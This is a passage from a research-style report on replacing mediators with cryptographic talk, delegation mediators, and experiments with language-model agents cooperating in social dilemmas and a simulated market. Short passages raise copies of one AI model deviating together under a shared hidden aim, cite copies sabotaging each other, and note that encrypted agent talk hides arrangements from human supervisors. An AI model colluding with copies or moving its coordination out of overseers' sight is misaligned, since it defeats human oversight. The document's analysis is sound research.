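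Each agent now thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the other will press ahead, just as it would if a mediator had told it to hold back.

Both agents could still cheat. A could fill the list with copies of pair 3, and B could return a "hold back" that it had encrypted itself, then press ahead. Each agent therefore has to prove that it followed the rules, without revealing its secrets. The whole exchange takes five messages. The number of re-encryptions is about 1.5 times the length of the list times a security parameter, which determines how unlikely cheating is to succeed. With four pairs and a parameter of 80, that is about 480 re-encryptions.

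A learns its recommendation first and could then break off, leaving B without one. If that happens, Dodis and colleagues have B choose the action that limits A's payoff the most. Here B presses ahead, so A gets at most 2, less than the 4.67 it expects when told to hold back. B has an incentive to carry out this threat, since pressing ahead is its best action if A holds back. In other games, punishing a cheat also hurts the punisher, so the cheat may not believe the threat.

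*Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, by Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, shows that two agents can replace a mediator without such empty threats exactly when every recommendation is worth at least as much to the agent that receives it as that agent's worst Nash equilibrium. The loading bay meets this condition, because the least valuable recommendation is worth 4.67 and each agent's worst Nash equilibrium is worth 2. The paper also constructs games, with four or more actions per agent, in which both agents prefer a mediated scheme to the only Nash equilibrium but can't reproduce the scheme by talking without empty threats.

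### Coalitions and faulty agents

In larger groups, several agents may cheat together. Halpern gives an example in which everyone chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In all other cases, everyone gets nothing. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two agents can gain by switching together. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no group of up to k agents can gain by switching together.

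Some agents may also be faulty or malicious, or have aims that nobody else knows. An equilibrium is t-immune if no group of up to t agents can make the others worse off by deviating. In the bargaining game where everyone gets 2 if all stay at the table, staying is k-resilient for every k, but it isn't 1-immune, because if one agent leaves, the others get nothing. A (k, t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune, and no coalition of up to k agents can gain by deviating, even with the help of t others.

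In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008) work out how many agents, n, are needed to implement a mediator in a (k, t)-robust way. The last four columns of this table apply their results to groups of 10 and 100 agents, showing the largest coalition, k, that each group can tolerate, first with no agents behaving arbitrarily and then with a few.

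| Condition | What the agents also need | Result | n = 10, t = 0 | n = 10, t = 2 | n = 100, t = 0 | n = 100, t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **n > 3k + 3t** | Nothing | Exact | 3 | 1 | 33 | 23 |
| **n > 2k + 3t** | A punishment and known payoffs | Exact | 4 | 1 | 49 | 34 |
| **n > 2k + 2t** | Broadcast | Approximate | 4 | 2 | 49 | 39 |
| **n > k + 3t** | Cryptography | Approximate | 9 | 3 | 99 | 69 |
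| **n > k + t** | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Approximate | 9 | 7 | 99 | 89 |

"Approximate" means that agents might still gain by deviating, but by no more than a small amount that the designers choose. The largest coalitions in the table matter only if the mediated scheme itself can withstand them, and many games have no such scheme.

A punishment here is a set of actions that leaves every agent worse off than in the equilibrium, even if up to k + t agents refuse to take part. It helps because the honest agents only need to notice that someone cheated, not work out who. With a punishment, three agents are enough to guard against one selfish agent.

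Elchanan Ben-Porath published a protocol for this case in 2003 that ran for a limited number of rounds, but Abraham and colleagues prove that no such protocol can work in general. In their counterexample, three agents hold parts of a secret. Each gets 1 if all of them learn it, 2 if it learns the secret and another agent doesn't, and −3 if it doesn't learn it. If the talk has to end by a known round, the last agent to learn the secret must do so in some particular round. Another agent can go silent in that round and still learn the secret, and by then it is too late for punishment to deter it. Protocols can avoid this by making the number of rounds random. The average number can still be small, but there is no guaranteed maximum.

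With broadcast, every agent receives the same message and knows that the others did too, so a cheating agent can't tell different agents different things. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted registry that lets agents check each other's digital signatures, so an agent can use a signed message to prove to a third party what another agent told it.

An old problem in distributed computing shows why signatures matter. A general sends an order to soldiers, but some of the group, possibly including the general, are traitors. The loyal soldiers must all do the same thing, and must follow the order if the general is loyal. A trusted mediator solves this by passing on one order to everyone. Without a mediator, a soldier may hear "attack" from the general and "the order was retreat" from another soldier. If messages are unsigned, the soldier can't tell which of the two is lying.

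Abraham and colleagues use variants of this problem to show that the conditions in the table can't be relaxed. For each condition, there is a game in which too few agents, with only the help listed, can't reproduce what a mediator achieves. For instance, guarding against one selfish and one arbitrary agent takes at least seven agents without help, or at least six with a punishment. These are worst cases, and many games need fewer agents.

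The results also explain why the number of parties mattered so much for mediators that collect reports. Games with one sender and one receiver have only two agents, so ordinary talk often cannot replace a mediator. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* points out that a mediator adds nothing to talk once three senders all know the facts, because the game then has four agents.

The same reasoning applies to firms that compete on price. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, some firms can share information about demand through a mediator but not through public talk. With four or more firms and a finite number of possible demand levels and prices, the theorems imply that private messages between the firms could replace the mediator. If the mediator is software that collects the firms' data, removing it would then not be enough to stop them from coordinating.

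### Late messages and behaviour after cheating

The conditions above assume that messages arrive in regular rounds. On the internet, a message may take any amount of time to arrive, so agents can't tell whether another agent has gone silent or its message is late. The agents must therefore be able to finish without waiting for k + t of them, even though those k + t may all be honest.

*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) shows that replacing a mediator with asynchronous talk typically takes another k + t agents. Without other help, an exact implementation is possible if n > 4k + 4t. If no agents behave arbitrarily, ten agents can then tolerate a coalition of two instead of three, and 100 agents a coalition of 24 instead of 33. If a small error is acceptable, n > 3k + 3t is again enough. With known payoffs and a punishment, n > 3k + 4t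 is enough for an exact implementation, provided that agents can leave instructions to punish the others in case the talk never ends. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that the condition n > 4k + 4t can't be weakened in general.

Most of these results concern Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no agent gain by being the first to deviate. An agent that has noticed cheating might no longer want to do its part. Sequential equilibrium is stricter because it requires each agent to do what is best at every point, given what it believes then. Gerardi (2000), in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, showed that five agents can meet this standard. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* lowered the number to four and extended the result to coalitions. The condition is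 the same as for Nash equilibrium, n > 3k with regular rounds and n > 4k without them.

The proof requires a coalition that receives messages that break the rules to believe that the other agents have cheated only in their messages to the coalition and have been honest with each other. The coalition then expects the others to finish correctly whatever it does, so it expects to gain nothing by deviating. The theory allows this belief, but real agents might interpret these messages differently.

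Laclau and colleagues handle the four-agent case without this assumption, but their solution is much more complicated. The agents run 11 protocols in parallel: a main one, six in which a particular pair never communicates directly, and four in which a particular agent never sends anything. If an agent cheats in the main protocol, the agents fall back on one that the cheater could not have spoiled.

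### What the theorems assume

All these protocols need secure channels that let the recipient be sure who sent a message. AI agents often communicate through a platform, which can read or change their messages unless they encrypt them. The agents also have to know the protocol and how likely the different types are. The results that rely on punishments assume the agents know each other's payoffs too. An agent with secret instructions therefore counts towards t, not k, which makes it harder to guard against under two of the conditions in the table.

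The assumption most likely to fail is that no coalition has more than k members. Abraham and colleagues mention that one player may hijack several nodes of a network, and *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* notes that one person can hold several identities online. The same concern seems to apply to copies of one AI model, which might deviate together without exchanging messages, although none of these theorems deals with language models.

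Suppose 40 of 100 agents run on the same model. If a shared flaw or hidden aim made them all deviate for their common benefit, the coalition would be larger than the 33 agents that direct talk can tolerate on its own. A punishment would raise that limit to 49. Treating all copies as one coalition is a cautious assumption, though, since copies of the same model sabotaged each other in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting translation tasks.

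### What a real mediator still saves

A mediator can coordinate 100 agents with 200 messages, one report from each agent and one recommendation to each. If the agents use secret sharing instead, they need 9,900 messages just to distribute their types, before any calculations, because each agent sends a share to the 99 others. According to Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, the running time grows in proportion to the number of agents, the number of rounds of messages the mediator would have needed, and the longest chain of steps in its calculation. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for leaks of private data between language-model agents, suggests secure computation as a possible remedy but lists its performance overhead as an open challenge.

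In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, Hubáček and Yeo consider this overhead too high where speed matters, and they think it is often unrealistic to assume that most anonymous participants are honest. They instead propose a smart contract, a public program on a blockchain that holds deposits from two agents and publicly recommends a joint action. Each agent then reports whether the other obeyed, and a complaint destroys the other's deposit.

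At the loading bay, the contract could require both agents to hold back every time. Each would deposit 2, so an agent that pressed ahead would gain 1 but lose its deposit. Welfare would be 12, compared with 10.5 under the best private recommendations. But deposits change the payoffs, so this is no longer cheap talk. An agent also loses nothing by making a false complaint, which makes extortion possible.

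Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results replace trust in a mediator with trust in the communication channels and sometimes in the public-key infrastructure. They argue that people may still find these easier to trust than an intermediary, especially online, where the groups that want to cooperate keep changing. Encrypted talk also makes it harder for human supervisors to see what the agents are arranging.

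A mediator can also stop agents from talking to each other. In one of Abraham and colleagues' examples, four agents get 1 each if they all pass. The third agent can instead guess a number that only the first one knows, and it gets 5 if it is right and −5 if it is wrong. The first two agents share the third one's result half the time. If the agents can talk only to the mediator, and it doesn't pass on the number, everyone passes. Once they can talk to each other, the first agent tells the third the number, and the first three all expect to gain. A protocol that replaces the mediator gives agents the channels they need to make such deals. In *Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk*, Lepinski, Micali and colleagues describe a form of talk that gives coalitions no extra power, but it requires special physical channels as well as cryptography.

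## Mediators that act for the agents who delegate to them

Unlike talk, a delegation mediator can bind agents, because it acts for them. In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) worked out what such a mediator can achieve.

The mediator first publishes a rule that assigns each possible group of delegators a probability distribution over the group's joint actions. Each agent then either delegates or picks its own action, and the mediator draws the delegators' actions from the distribution for their group. The rule is a mediated equilibrium if every agent does best to delegate when all the others do. Agents tell the mediator only whether they delegate. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that richer messages wouldn't add any equilibria.

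### The prisoner's dilemma with a mediator

In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, a mediator that cooperates for two delegators and defects for a lone one adds a third row and column to the game:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The row agent can compare delegating with defecting one column at a time:

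- If the other agent cooperates, both choices pay 3, because the mediator defects for a lone delegator.
- If the other agent defects, both choices pay 1.
- If the other agent delegates, delegating pays 2 and defecting pays 1.

Delegating weakly dominates defecting, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. It beats cooperating in every column, by 3 to 2, 1 to 0 and 2 to 0. When both agents delegate, welfare is 4, twice what any recommendation can achieve in this game.

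An agent that ignores a recommendation doesn't change what the other agent does. With delegation, however, the mediator commits to cooperate only if both agents delegate. If one agent stays out, the mediator defects on the other's behalf, and the payoff of the agent that stayed out falls from 2 to 1.

In return, a delegating agent gives up the ability to respond to anything it learns after delegating, or to veto an action its user would object to. It keeps only the right not to delegate, which is worth less if the mediator uses the agents that delegate to punish those that don't.

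The prisoner's dilemma is an unusually easy case, because defecting both protects the lone delegator and punishes the agent that stayed out. At the loading bay, these two aims conflict. The mediator can have both delegators hold back, which gives them 6 each, a total of 12, compared with 10.5 under the best recommendations. But if it also held back for a lone delegator, the other agent could press ahead and get 7.

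Suppose the mediator instead presses ahead for a lone delegator one time in five. An agent that stays out then expects 5.6 from pressing ahead and 5.2 from holding back, so it does better by delegating. But a lone delegator facing an agent that always presses ahead expects only 1.6, and it could have had 2 by holding back on its own.

### How far delegation can raise welfare

Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, compare delegation both with mere recommendations and with full central control. In one of their examples, slightly adapted here, ten agents each send a job to one of two machines. The left machine always takes 1.1 minutes. The right machine takes no time if at most nine jobs use it, and one minute if all ten do. The right machine is always faster for each agent, so everyone uses it whatever a mediator recommends, and the waits add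 up to ten minutes.

If every agent delegates, a delegation mediator can send one randomly chosen job to the left machine. If anyone stays out, it sends all the delegators' jobs to the right machine. An agent that delegates expects to wait 0.11 minutes, while one that stays out waits at least a minute. The total wait falls to 1.1 minutes, the lowest possible. The same method works in every symmetric game, where the agents are interchangeable. The mediator picks at random among the best outcomes, so everyone has the same expected payoff.

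When agents differ, the best outcome may require one of them to accept less than it can get alone. Suppose two agents have jobs of size 1 and 2.41, and each job can run on a fast or a slow machine. The wait on the fast machine equals the total size of the jobs there, and the wait on the slow machine is 3.83 times the total size of the jobs there. The total wait, weighted by job size, is lowest if the small job goes to the slow machine, where it waits 3.83. But the small job never waits more than 3.41 on the fast machine, so its owner would refuse to delegate to a mediator that sends it to the slow one. In the best mediated equilibrium, the weighted total wait is 21% higher than the minimum.

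Davis and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for two jobs when waits are proportional to load. They also show that delegation sometimes does no better than the best Nash equilibrium when jobs are unequal and waiting times are arbitrary.

### Groups that stay out together

A mediated equilibrium is k-strong if no group of up to k agents can all gain by deviating together, much like the k-resilient equilibria described earlier. It is strong if this holds for groups of any size. Delegating in the prisoner's dilemma is a strong mediated equilibrium because no joint alternative gives both agents more than 2.

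Tennenholtz gives two conditions under which a symmetric game has such an equilibrium with the highest possible welfare. A strong equilibrium exists if the game is balanced, which means roughly that the gains from cooperation can be shared in a way that no group could improve on by itself. A k-strong equilibrium exists if the number of agents is divisible by k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k).

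An example with pairs shows why divisibility matters. Suppose any two of three agents can split 6 points as they like and leave the third with nothing. Whatever the mediator does, some pair ends up with at most 4 points between them, so both could gain by leaving the mediator. With four agents, two pairs can form, so the mediator can give each agent 3 points. A pair that leaves the mediator can still get only 6 points in total, so its members can't both gain.

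If the number of agents is even, no pair can guarantee itself more than an equal share of the maximum welfare. If one pair could, every pair could at the same time, and their total would exceed the maximum. If the number of agents is divisible by k!, the same argument applies to every group of up to k agents. This covers groups of up to five among 120 agents, but only pairs among 100. If the number isn't divisible by k!, a k-strong equilibrium may or may not exist. These limits come from the game itself and are separate from the coalition sizes that talk protocols can withstand.

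Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz studied routing mediators, which see what the other agents have chosen before acting for the delegators. A routing mediator can do this because it sits at a point that all traffic passes through, such as a network router. They showed that when all agents have the same options, and agents that choose the same option get the same payoff, a routing mediator can always reach the outcome that is best for the worst-off agent, and no group gains by staying out. The agents can still differ in other ways, such as the size of their jobs.

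One threat that achieves this is to have all the delegators copy an agent that stayed out. They then get the same payoff as that agent, so at least one of the agents that stayed out must have the lowest payoff in the game. The mediator chose its outcome to make the lowest payoff as high as possible, so this agent gains nothing by staying out. But this scheme lets the mediator see everyone's choices, including those of agents that never agreed to use it.

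### Conditional commitments without a mediator

Agents can also make conditional commitments directly to each other. In *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), each of two agents chooses a device that picks the agent's action based on the other agent's device. In the paper's example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer has the same effect as delegating in the table above.

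The devices must respond to each other's rules, not to the resulting actions. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. A shop can avoid this by responding only to the price printed in its competitor's advertisement.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any two-agent game with finitely many actions, a single set of commitment devices can support in equilibrium every feasible pair of expected payoffs that gives each agent at least what it could get if the other tried to minimize its payoff. Using the devices is voluntary, so an agent can also play the original game without committing itself. The result is called a folk theorem because it matches a classic one for repeated games, but here the agents play only once.

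In the proof, each agent submits a plan, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to draw a joint action. As long as one agent picks its number at random, the other can't influence the draw. If the plans differ, each agent plays its fallback action, which it chose to limit the other's payoff.

Suppose two agents want the same item. If only one fights for it, that agent gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get nothing. Fighting is dominant, so recommendations can't improve on 2 each. With the devices, both can submit a plan in which the draw decides who gives in, so each expects 5. An agent that submits a different plan faces an opponent that fights, and gets at most 2.

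*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the theorem to agents with private information, where the payoffs also have to be incentive compatible. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that reveal an agent's private information under chosen conditions, and shows when this allows full cooperation without a mediator.

### Two early learning systems

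A mediator's threat to punish agents that don't delegate does no harm in equilibrium, because nobody triggers it. But agents that learn by trial and error may trigger it many times before they all delegate. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) compared a mediator that punishes agents for staying out with one that doesn't.

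Under the Pareto mediator, each agent submits an action and states whether it delegates. The mediator calculates what everyone would get from the submitted actions. It then keeps the other agents' actions fixed and looks for new actions for the delegators that raise their total payoff without making any of them worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, if two delegators both submit "defect", the mediator makes both cooperate, and each gets 2 instead of 1. Delegating an action is never worse than playing it alone when there are two agents, but it can be when there are more.

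In tests with simple learning algorithms on randomly generated games, the punishing mediator did as well as the Pareto mediator only in the smallest games, with two agents and two actions each. It fell further behind as the games grew.

In another test, agents reserved tables at 300 restaurants, with preferences based on Yelp reviews. If any agents stayed out, the punishing mediator sent all the delegators to a restaurant that one of the agents who stayed out had chosen, which left most of the delegators without a table. The Pareto mediator did nearly as well as a central planner when the mediator knew the agents' preferences. When those preferences depended mostly on information the mediator lacked, it did much better than the planner, because agents could choose not to delegate.

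The last test was a simulated world in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. At the start of each episode, two agents chose whether to delegate all their later actions to a mediator. They learned to always delegate to the Pareto mediator but never learned to delegate to the punishing one. An agent that tried the punishing mediator usually did so alone, and both agents then got low rewards.

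In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the mediator learned how to act for delegators while the agents learned whether to delegate. A simple mediator that only maximised the delegators' total reward was enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator almost always cooperated when both agents delegated and defected when only one did.

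That version failed when agents could benefit from others' cooperation without delegating. Suppose three agents can each put one point into a pot, and the total is doubled and split equally among all three. If all contribute, each gains 1. If the mediator contributes for delegators even when only two agents delegate, the third gains 1.33 by neither delegating nor contributing, while the two delegators gain only 0.33 each.

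The researchers therefore added two conditions to the mediator's training. An agent that delegates must expect at least as much as it would get by staying out, and an agent that stays out must expect no more than it would get by joining. Each condition had a weight that rose whenever the mediator violated it. In effect, the training reward counted delegators more heavily when they had too little reason to stay, and subtracted some of what outsiders gained.

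For three agents, the best solution is to contribute for a pair of delegators only 75% of the time, which lowers the third agent's gain from staying out to 1. The mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time. The difference between the two versions was larger in bigger groups:

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegation rate, simple mediator** | 66% | 16% | 12% |
| **Delegation rate, with both conditions** | 92% | 96% | 93% |
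| **Reward (0 to 1), simple mediator** | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Reward (0 to 1), with both conditions** | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Longer commitments increased welfare further. In one game with two rounds, cooperating in the first round meant that agent A lost 1 point and agent B gained 4, while cooperating in the second gave each of them 2. Both got 0 for mutual defection. When the agents could decide separately for each round, A delegated in the first round only 1% of the time. When one decision covered both rounds, A delegated 99% of the time, because it gained 1 point overall. The mediator can achieve more when agents give up control for longer, because each agent then needs to benefit only on average across the rounds.

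These were small neural networks playing simple games whose best outcomes the researchers already knew. The results show that a mediator can learn to keep agents willing to delegate, but they don't show how well this works in complex environments.

### Why would anyone delegate, and who writes the rule?

Agents may never start delegating. In the mediated prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent facing a defector gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. But even a small chance that the other agent will delegate makes delegating the better choice. Talk can also help, because an agent that plans to defect gets 1 whether the other agent delegates or defects, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to delegate.

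The objection is more serious when carrying out the mediator's threats hurts the agent it acts for, as at the loading bay or in the restaurant game, because a lone delegator may then do worse than if it had not delegated. Tennenholtz describes a remedy that works if the mediator can credibly promise payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could offer 0.1 points to any agent that delegates alone. Delegating would then be better than defecting whatever the other agent did, so both would delegate and the mediator would pay nothing.

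Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Group Dominant Strategies* extends this idea to all the games covered by their routing result. If the mediator promises suitable payments, delegating becomes the best choice for every agent and every group, whatever the others do. The mediator again pays nothing if all agents delegate, but they have to believe that it could pay.

Another objection is that somebody has to choose the mediator's rule. This is harder because, by the folk theorem, many different outcomes can be equilibria. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* includes a prisoner's dilemma in which the second agent can also sacrifice itself, getting nothing while the first agent gets 5. The trained mediator chose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40%. On average, this gives the first agent 3.2 and the second 1.2. Both do better than the 1 they each get from mutual defection,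 but nearly all the gain goes to the first.

A mediator can leave an agent worse off even when the agent is free to stay out. Suppose the mediator at the loading bay always presses ahead for a lone delegator, so an agent that stays out gets at most 2. If both delegate, the mediator lets the first agent go ahead 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The second agent expects 2.5 from delegating, so it delegates, although it would expect 4.67 in the randomised equilibrium without a mediator. A designer could use this to favour itself or a client.

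In symmetric games, a rule that treats agents equally can also achieve the highest welfare, so it is the obvious choice. For other games, Kalai and colleagues suggest offering only devices that lead to efficient or fair outcomes, but somebody must still decide what counts as fair. Peleg and Procaccia characterise which methods of choosing outcomes from agents' preferences a mediator can implement so that no group gains by deviating. The agents could also choose the rule themselves, and researchers have begun to test this with language models that propose mediators and vote on them.

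## Mediation tested against talk among self-interested language-model agents

Three studies from 2026 gave mediators to language-model agents prompted to pursue only their own gains. Two of the studies used delegation mediators, with rules that the agents proposed and voted on. The third used a mediator that proposed trades, which went ahead only if both sides accepted. A mediator that guaranteed the delivery of goods did better than talk alone. The mediator that proposed trades came close to the best possible result when it knew exactly what each side wanted, but did worse than direct negotiation when it knew little.

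### Agents that write their own mediator

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, was the first test of delegation with language models. One of its four games is the prisoner's dilemma, and the others are social dilemmas too:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium is for both to charge 2.
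- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a business decides whether to share its returns. If both cooperate, they get 10 each. If the investor pays and the business keeps everything, the business gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. In the only equilibrium, neither cooperates and both get 4.
- In the public goods game, three agents have 1 point each. Whatever they contribute grows by half and is then split equally, so an agent gets back only half of each point it contributes.

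With a mediator, each game had three steps. First, every agent proposed a rule for what the mediator would do for the agents that delegated to it, depending on how many did. The agents then approved any number of proposals, and the one with the most approvals won. Finally, knowing the winning rule, each agent either delegated to the mediator or acted for itself. The mediator had to choose the same action for every agent that delegated, so it couldn't, for example, send one to a fast service provider and another to a slow one.

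The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They met in every possible combination, three times each. Tewolde and colleagues also tested other arrangements. Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of playing another round and could see the last three. Under contracts, agents proposed payments tied to particular actions, which became binding once everyone had signed. In this table, 0 is the welfare when everyone defects and 1 is the welfare when everyone cooperates:

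| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Letting agents change partners and see each other's records did less well, with an average of 0.32 at best.

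Nearly all of the lead that contracts have over mediation comes from the public goods game. That game has three players, and a sound mediator must stop contributing if even one stays out. If each agent independently delegates 80% of the time, two agents both delegate 64% of the time, but three all delegate only 51% of the time. Unlike mediation, contracts have the drawback of moving points between agents. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied greatly between repeats.

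### What the theorem promises, and what the agents did

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation can work in any game with an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other combination of actions. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator plays the better actions if everyone delegates and the equilibrium actions if anyone stays out. An agent that stays out alone therefore can't get more than its equilibrium payoff.

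The proof also covers the proposals and the vote. Suppose every agent plans to propose this mediator and not to approve or delegate to any other. Then no agent gains by proposing or approving something else, because the others wouldn't use it. These plans form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning each agent's plan is its best choice at every stage, including stages the plan would never reach.

The theorem also guarantees that a good equilibrium exists under contracts, and under repetition and one version of reputation if another round is likely enough. In the experiment, results under these arrangements ranged from 0.23 to 0.80, so the existence of a good equilibrium was a poor predictor of how often the agents would reach it. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of them.

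Most of the proposed mediators made delegating a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of them did. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals were likely to fail in both of these games, while Qwen's were likely to fail in the traveller's dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game.

A mediator's rule can fail by rewarding agents that don't delegate. In the public goods game, if the mediator contributes even when only two of the three agents delegate, the third gains by staying out, as in the similar game with learning agents. In the traveller's dilemma, if the mediator charges 5 for a single delegator as it does for two, the other agent can stay out, charge 4 and earn 6.

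Voting filtered out many bad proposals. Except in the public goods game, at least one proposed mediator won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and one good proposal was often sufficient for everyone to cooperate.

Even a sound rule doesn't always make delegating the safest choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can safely delegate whatever the other agent does, but no rule makes this possible in the trust game. Suppose only the investor delegates. If the mediator invests for it and the business keeps the returns, the investor gets nothing, when it could have had 4. If the mediator doesn't invest and the business shares, the investor gets 6, when it could have had 10. So the investor needs some confidence that the business will delegate too.

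The weaker models often failed to delegate. Under mediation, Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged 0.85 to 0.87 on the scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.76, Qwen 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. Agents answered by giving a probability for each action. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was best but still submitted a random mixture to "stay unpredictable". Randomising is useful against an opponent that would exploit a pattern, but here it only makes cooperation less likely, because the mediator's rule already protects an agent that delegates. The paper gives no comparable explanation for Qwen. GPT-4o and Qwen were both better at accepting contracts than at delegating, which partly explains why contracts did better on average.

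Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. After 1,000 steps, welfare reached 1.00 under mediation, but it also reached 1.00 under contracts and 0.99 under repetition, so selection left almost no difference between these arrangements. Without any mechanism, welfare fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the models that occasionally cooperated disappeared from the population. The simulation only changed the shares of six fixed models, so none of them could learn new ways to exploit a mediator.

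The agents seem to have cooperated out of self-interest, as the theory predicts. When GPT-5.2 classified the agents' written reasoning, the most common justifications under all the mechanisms were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy.

### The missing comparison with talk

CoopEval does not test talk alone. Tewolde and colleagues left it out, along with private recommendations and arrangements in which one player commits to a strategy before the others move, because defecting remains the dominant strategy under all three.

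This is a good reason if agents always maximise their payoffs, but language models don't always do so. GPT-4o often cooperated even without a mechanism, as people do. The study therefore can't show how much of the rise from 0.07 to 0.70 could have come from talk. Also, only the agents with a mediator saw each other's proposals before they played, although a proposal can't reveal much about its author's plans.

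Talk would have been a strong alternative to mediation in the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check. Mediation raised the average payoff in that game from 3.67 to 4.71 out of a possible 5. Letting agents see each other's records raised it to 4.96, and contracts only to 4.33. In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment with a similar game, a single word from each agent was enough to bring almost every group to the better outcome.

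### A market in which agents can break promises

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared mediation with talk in a simulated market of 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. The market has three goods, and each agent can produce only one of them, at a cost of 1 per unit. An agent gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two goods and nothing from consuming its own. If it makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each good it needs, its net gain is 6 − 2 = 4.

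Agents barter with seven to nine neighbours. One agent proposes a swap, and the other can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. A fifth of all stored goods spoils each round, so agents have to keep trading. They can send private messages to their neighbours and public messages to everyone whether or not there is a mediator, so the experiment tests what a mediator adds to talk.

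The agents again voted on the rule for a delegation mediator, but they decided separately for each trade whether to use the mediator. The rule could be to complete the trade as proposed, to split the difference between unequal quantities, or to cancel the trade. If both sides delegated, the mediator carried out the rule, and neither could cheat. If only one side delegated, the mediator acted for that side, and the other could still cheat.

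Each run lasted 200 rounds. Four extra agents that always cheated joined after round 50, four more after round 100, and eight more after round 150. The table gives the utility that an average honest agent earned in each period:

| Rounds | Cheating agents | Talk alone | Talk and mediation | Advantage of mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1–50** | 0 | 318 | 359 | 13% |
| **51–100** | 4 | 310 | 388 | 25% |
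| **101–150** | 8 | 298 | 402 | 35% |
| **151–200** | 16 | 283 | 407 | 44% |
| **Total** | | 1,209 | 1,556 | 29% |

The mediator mainly ensured that both sides delivered what they had agreed, much as an escrow service does. It didn't find trading partners or suggest what to exchange. The gain therefore comes from enforcement as well as coordination, and a mediator that only recommended trades might not have achieved it. The advantage grew as more cheats arrived, which fits this explanation.

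Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades. Ng and Shen report that none of the direct trades ended in cheating, and suggest that the option of mediation deterred it. Agents may also have delegated the risky trades and dealt directly only with partners they already trusted. The paper gives no comparable cheating rate for the market with talk alone.

Some results are harder to explain. Honest agents with a mediator earned more in each successive period, even though more and more of the other agents were cheats. The honest agents may have learned to use the mediator better. A 200-round run without cheats would have tested this, but Ng and Shen didn't do one. The market with talk alone also produced less utility despite having far more trades, 12,563 compared with 8,330.

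Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. In a later run with the same mediator, they replaced the simple cheats with agents told to sabotage the market, and the honest agents earned 1,773. Ng and Shen suggest that clumsy saboteurs gave the honest agents more opportunities to trade, but chance alone might cause a difference of this size.

The prompts also differed. Agents with a mediator read that delegation was their "strongest tool against defection" and that they should delegate when a partner had a history of cheating. Agents that could only talk received no similar advice. The comparison would have been fairer if their prompt had advised them to check a partner's record before trading.

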